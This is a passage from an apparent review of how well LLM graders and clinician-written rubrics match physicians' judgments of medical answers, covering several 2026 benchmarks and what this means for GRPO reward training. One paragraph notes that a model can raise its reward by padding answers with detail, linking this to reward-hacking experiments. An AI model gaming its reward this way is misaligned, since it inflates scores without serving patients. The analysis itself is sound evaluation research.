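To improve a grader, a developer first has to find out where its grading differs from clinicians'. Clinicians may object to the criteria, accept the criteria but apply them differently, or agree with the criteria and verdicts but still prefer an answer with a lower score. The last case could arise with the earlier question about a child's cold medicine. A paediatrician could approve all six criteria and every verdict, yet object that answer B, which gives neither warning, earns twice the reward of answer A.

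Agreement on the ranking matters most for training with GRPO, but it is the hardest kind to test, and researchers have more evidence on the other two.

### Whether clinicians accept the criteria

Clinicians who review finished criteria approve nearly all of them. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases that verified doctors had answered in English and Chinese online medical communities. A small language model turned the doctors' advice into 16,702 weighted criteria. Two physicians checked the 292 criteria from 50 random cases and accepted 95.9% and 91.1% of them as accurate and relevant.

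Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found similar approval in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, a specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each one, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, and both reviewers approved 93.6% without changes.

These rates are weaker evidence than they look because the two reviewers rarely flagged the same criteria. Of the 65 criteria that at least one reviewer flagged, the published counts imply that both flagged at most three. If each reviewer misses nearly everything the other notices, both could easily have missed a fault in a criterion they approved.

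The physicians who wrote HealthBench made mistakes too. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original criteria, not from the translation or differences between countries. In a conversation about postpartum depression, an answer could earn 7 points for suggesting a skipped or split antidepressant dose, but lose 10 for doing so without advising the user to ask her psychiatrist. Another rubric deducted 8 points for telling a user what to do as the ambulance arrived, which should have earned points, and one criterion was cut off mid-sentence.

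A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In a chest-pain conversation translated from Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 told a Japanese user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 on a literal translation of the rubric, which required the Brazilian numbers, and 0.84 on the version adapted for Japan. Across conversations that needed no changes themselves, 17.7% of the reworded criteria led to a different verdict on the same answer. Judging unchanged criteria a second time altered 7.3% of verdicts, so most of the changed verdicts came from the rewording.

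This supports Mutisya and colleagues' concern about regional bias, but a leaderboard would not have shown it. Switching to the Japanese rubrics raised the average score by only 0.03 and changed the order of about 14 of the 153 pairs of models. Errors in individual verdicts partly cancel when a benchmark averages them.

Physicians may also approve a criterion without thinking that every answer needs it. The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* has 30 physician-written criteria for each case. When physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. A reward for meeting all 30 criteria therefore trains a model to include far more than a physician would. The low figure doesn't mean that the answers were bad, because busy physicians write briefly and the benchmark's developers had removed cases that were easy for language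 models.

### Whether graders apply the criteria as clinicians do

HealthBench's grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. Later studies report higher figures, but their findings differ on whether graders agree with physicians as closely as physicians agree with one another.

| Study | Physicians with one another | Graders with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.76 (GPT-4.1) |
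| *ClinConsensus* | 0.77 | 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.78 (Qwen3-8B), 0.83 (Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts) |
| Hisada and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.85 (nine graders) |

The 0.89 in the first row is based on the two physicians and 292 criteria described above, so it may reflect those two physicians' judgment as much as that of physicians in general.

*ClinConsensus* has by far the largest sample. Two groups of physicians judged answers from 11 language models to 250 cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. The first group had 90 physicians, most of them still in training, and the second had 45, who were more senior. The two groups' agreement ranged from 0.71 on answers from Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2.

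The benchmark's developers then trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 physician verdicts. The trained grader matched both groups better than GPT-5.1 did. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, since an 8-billion-parameter model costs little to run. The test answers came from models whose answers weren't in the training data, but they appear to cover the same 250 cases as the training answers. The grader may therefore have learned how physicians read those particular criteria, and it could do worse on new ones.

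Hisada and colleagues compared their graders with agreed verdicts instead of individual physicians' verdicts. Two physicians independently judged whether an answer met each criterion and gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements, which produced 997 agreed verdicts. All nine graders matched these verdicts better than the two physicians had matched each other.

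That comparison makes the graders look better than they are. Against the agreed verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90, higher than every grader. But those scores are inflated, because the physicians' own verdicts helped form the agreed ones. The truth is probably between the two comparisons, with the best graders performing close to the level of a single careful physician.

A grader can also agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other just by being more consistent. Suppose two physicians each misjudge 10% of criteria, independently of each other. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the criteria, while a perfect grader will agree with each of them on 90%. A grader that misjudges 5% of the criteria, again independently, will still agree with each physician on 86%.

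In the same study, graders working in English did less well on 52 conversations that have physician verdicts in HealthBench's public data. They reached only 0.67, below the 0.73 that the physicians reached with one another. The HealthBench verdicts concern only the consensus criteria, while most of the Japanese verdicts concern criteria written for a single conversation. This fits the idea that case-specific criteria are easier to grade, although settling the disagreements may also have made the Japanese verdicts easier to match.

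### Newer graders are often stricter than physicians

In the HealthBench data, GPT-4.1 was more lenient about factual errors than physicians were. Newer graders tend to be stricter than physicians on case-specific criteria. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the *ClinConsensus* criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. In the Japanese study, every grader's scores were lower than those from the agreed verdicts, by an average of 0.05 to 0.22. The strictest grader, GPT-6.1-Sol, also matched the physicians worst. Letting a grader reason before its verdict didn't help. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.85 without reasoning and 0.82 to 0.83 with it.

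Much of the difference may stem from how explicit an answer has to be. In one *ClinConsensus* case, a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure had nearly fainted and had chest tightness on exertion. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a sensible overview that mentioned the warning signs. The criteria required specifics, such as when to seek emergency care and a warning not to adjust medicines alone. Some physicians accepted general advice as sufficient and others didn't, so the two groups' macro F1 on this answer was only 0.25.

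Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of language models attributed about a third of a weak grader's mistakes to treating implied content as stated. Many physicians are willing to do the same, so some of those "mistakes" may be verdicts that a reasonable physician would give.

The grader's strictness also matters for training. Being equally strict with every answer would do no harm under GRPO, but a grader that is strict only about implied content penalizes brief answers more than exhaustive ones. The model can then raise its reward by stating what a physician would have considered implied, which is another way training could produce the long answers seen in the reward-hacking experiments.

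### Whether the scores rank answers as clinicians would

The largest study of rankings comes from Canvas Medical, a company that makes software for patient records. Its product Hyperscribe drafts entries for the record from audio of a consultation. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) used Hyperscribe to compare rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by a language model across 823 segments of consultations, 736 of them real. Canvas Medical paid for the study and employs several of the people who ran it.

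For each case, two clinicians worked separately. Each compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, usually with about five criteria. A language model then used that rubric to score each of the two notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Nearly half the time, a language model applying a clinician's own criteria didn't reliably reproduce that clinician's choice between two notes. Some of the failed rubrics were probably early drafts, and some pairs of notes were nearly equal. One clinician described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

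The study used 1,646 of the successful rubrics, two per case, and the best note typically outscored the worst by 83 points out of 100. But a large gap was almost guaranteed, because the clinicians had written the criteria while looking at those two notes, and Shah and colleagues had discarded the rubrics that couldn't separate them. Scoring notes the clinicians never saw is a better test of the rubrics.

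For that test, OpenAI's o3 wrote a third rubric for each case, which had four to six criteria and did not have to pass the check. Seven successive versions of Hyperscribe each produced ten notes per case. The scoring model applied all three rubrics to the ten notes, and each rubric's scores gave a ranking.

To compare two rankings, the team used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of notes:

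$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If one rubric ranks four notes A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, the rankings differ on two of the six pairs (A and B, C and D) and match on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and around zero for unrelated ones. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.55 means two rubrics put about 35 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order.

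| Hyperscribe version | Median score of the notes | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. More structured data | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Switching models to save money | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
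| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly more with one another than with o3's. After newer language models improved the notes, clinicians' rubrics agreed more with o3's than with one another in versions 5 and 6, and about equally with both in version 7.

Shah and colleagues attribute part of the change to a ceiling effect. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When nearly all the notes are good, their ranking depends on small matters on which clinicians disagree, so the agreement between clinicians' rubrics falls.

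The team also concludes that the model-written rubrics improved, because a ceiling effect alone should have lowered o3's agreement with clinicians as well. The rubrics themselves can't have improved, since o3 wrote a single set of 823 and only the notes changed. Perhaps o3's criteria happened to cover the faults that remained in the better notes. Ties may also have played a part, since many notes had full marks and the team doesn't explain how it counted tied pairs. Either way, leads of 0.07 and 0.03 are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

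A more basic limitation is that no clinician ranked the ten notes. A language model produced every ranking by applying a written rubric, so the "clinician" figures measure agreement between two rubrics. The study shows that o3's rubric could replace a second clinician's for sorting good notes, at about $0.02 per rubric instead of $29.50, but not that clinicians would choose either ranking. The rubrics also measured whether a note faithfully recorded the consultation, which is easier to check than whether medical advice is good.

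The falling agreement is still a concern for reinforcement learning, because a model's answers also become more alike in quality as it improves. In version 5, two clinicians' rubrics ranked about three in ten pairs of notes in opposite orders. If agreement fell that low during training, the choice of clinician would often decide which answer the model learned from. It might then be better to average the rewards from several rubrics or to stop training.

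### Correlations with physicians' scores

Yan and colleagues compared automatic scores more directly with clinicians' own, by correlating them with their two physicians' scores on the 50 sampled cases. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 for the grader with a rubric and 0.26 for a holistic judge without one. The holistic judge tended to give high scores, even to answers with serious faults such as a missed contraindication.

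The result favours rubrics, but less strongly than it first appears. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50. The physicians also seem to have scored answers against the same criteria as the rubric grader, which would put a judge without those criteria at a disadvantage. That judge might have matched the physicians better if they had given each answer an overall mark.

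The correlations in the Japanese study are higher. The best grader's scores correlated at 0.78 with the scores from the agreed verdicts, and the other eight graders' correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. The best grader's score for a conversation differed from the agreed score by 0.14 on average, while the two physicians' scores differed from each other by 0.24. Here too, everyone used the same rubric.

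Both studies compare scores across different conversations. Some conversations are harder than others, and a grader can correlate fairly well with clinicians just by giving low scores to answers on the hard ones. This doesn't help under GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. The better test suggested earlier for ClinRM, in which clinicians rank several answers from one model, would avoid this problem, as long as the clinicians didn't see a rubric. In preference studies of trained systems, such as CLR-voyance, clinicians do compare answers to the same question, but the answers come from different models, so they usually differ more than answers in a GRPO group would.

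### Studies that found larger gaps

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarize two studies from July 2026 that are less encouraging about automatic evaluation in general. Shi and colleagues found that ratings from more than 400 physicians on real cases from several centres differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five language-model judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury improved agreement only a little.

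The jury result is particularly relevant to rewards because combining several graders is an obvious way to reduce errors. This works when the graders make different mistakes, but a majority vote will keep any mistake that most of them share.

Agreement seems to be better when the task is narrow. Bokov and colleagues also cite Croxford and colleagues, who found high agreement between language-model judges and people on summaries of clinical records, where the judge can check the summary against its source. Human graders also benefit from specific questions. Shah and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes by Walker and colleagues, in which people using a general nine-item quality scale hardly agreed.

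### Accuracy, safety and empathy

Bokov and colleagues measured how closely a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, agreed with physicians on each of several qualities. Language models wrote second opinions on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and six physicians scored a sample of the opinions from 0 to 3. The team then tuned the judge's instructions separately for each quality and tested it on other cases.

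| Quality | Average distance from the physicians' scores |
|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.50 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 0.63 |
| Use of the available data | 0.67 |
| Setting priorities | 0.70 |
| Coherent reasoning | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 |

The judge did worst on safety and the final conclusion, the two qualities a patient would probably care about most. Its error on the final conclusion is larger than if it had given every opinion a 1.5, since no score between 0 and 3 is more than 1.5 away from that. The error measure appears to include a penalty for failing to return a score, which may explain part of the error. Tuning the instructions cut the error on the facts of the case from 1.22 to 0.63, but didn't help with safety or the final conclusion.

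The sample is too small to support the exact order. The team set aside 30 cases for this test, but the published averages and standard deviations are consistent with only six or nine physician ratings for each quality. The results justify checking a grader on safety separately, but don't establish that safety is always harder to grade than diagnosis.

Empathy and communication weren't among the eight qualities, and the earlier studies offer mixed evidence on them. CLR-voyance's grader agreed with physicians more on accuracy than on communication, while ClinRM, in an easier test, agreed with them more on communication.

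How specific a criterion is may matter more than which quality it measures. "Recommends a troponin test" and "contains no factual errors" both concern accuracy, but a grader can settle the first by finding one phrase and has to check every sentence to settle the second. "Uses everyday words" is likewise easier to judge than "responds with empathy".

Empathy is also difficult to put into a rubric. The clinicians Shah and colleagues surveyed named patients' emotional content as one of the hardest judgements to turn into criteria, along with the documentation of treatment plans and who had said what. A grader that applies an empathy criterion perfectly may still miss what the clinician had in mind.

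There is even less evidence on legal compliance. *ClinConsensus* gave the people writing its criteria examples based on Chinese law, such as that an answer shouldn't recommend drugs the national regulator hasn't approved. But it reports agreement for each answering model, not for each type of criterion. Rules like the one on unapproved drugs should be among the easiest to check, because a program could look up whether a drug is approved.

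None of these five studies asked patients for ratings. The closest evidence comes from the 50 lay readers in the G-CARL study, who found its explanations much easier to understand than one would expect from the automatic scores for expression. Physicians are the right people to check automatic grading of a dose, but it would make more sense to compare automatic grades for clarity or kindness with patients' ratings.
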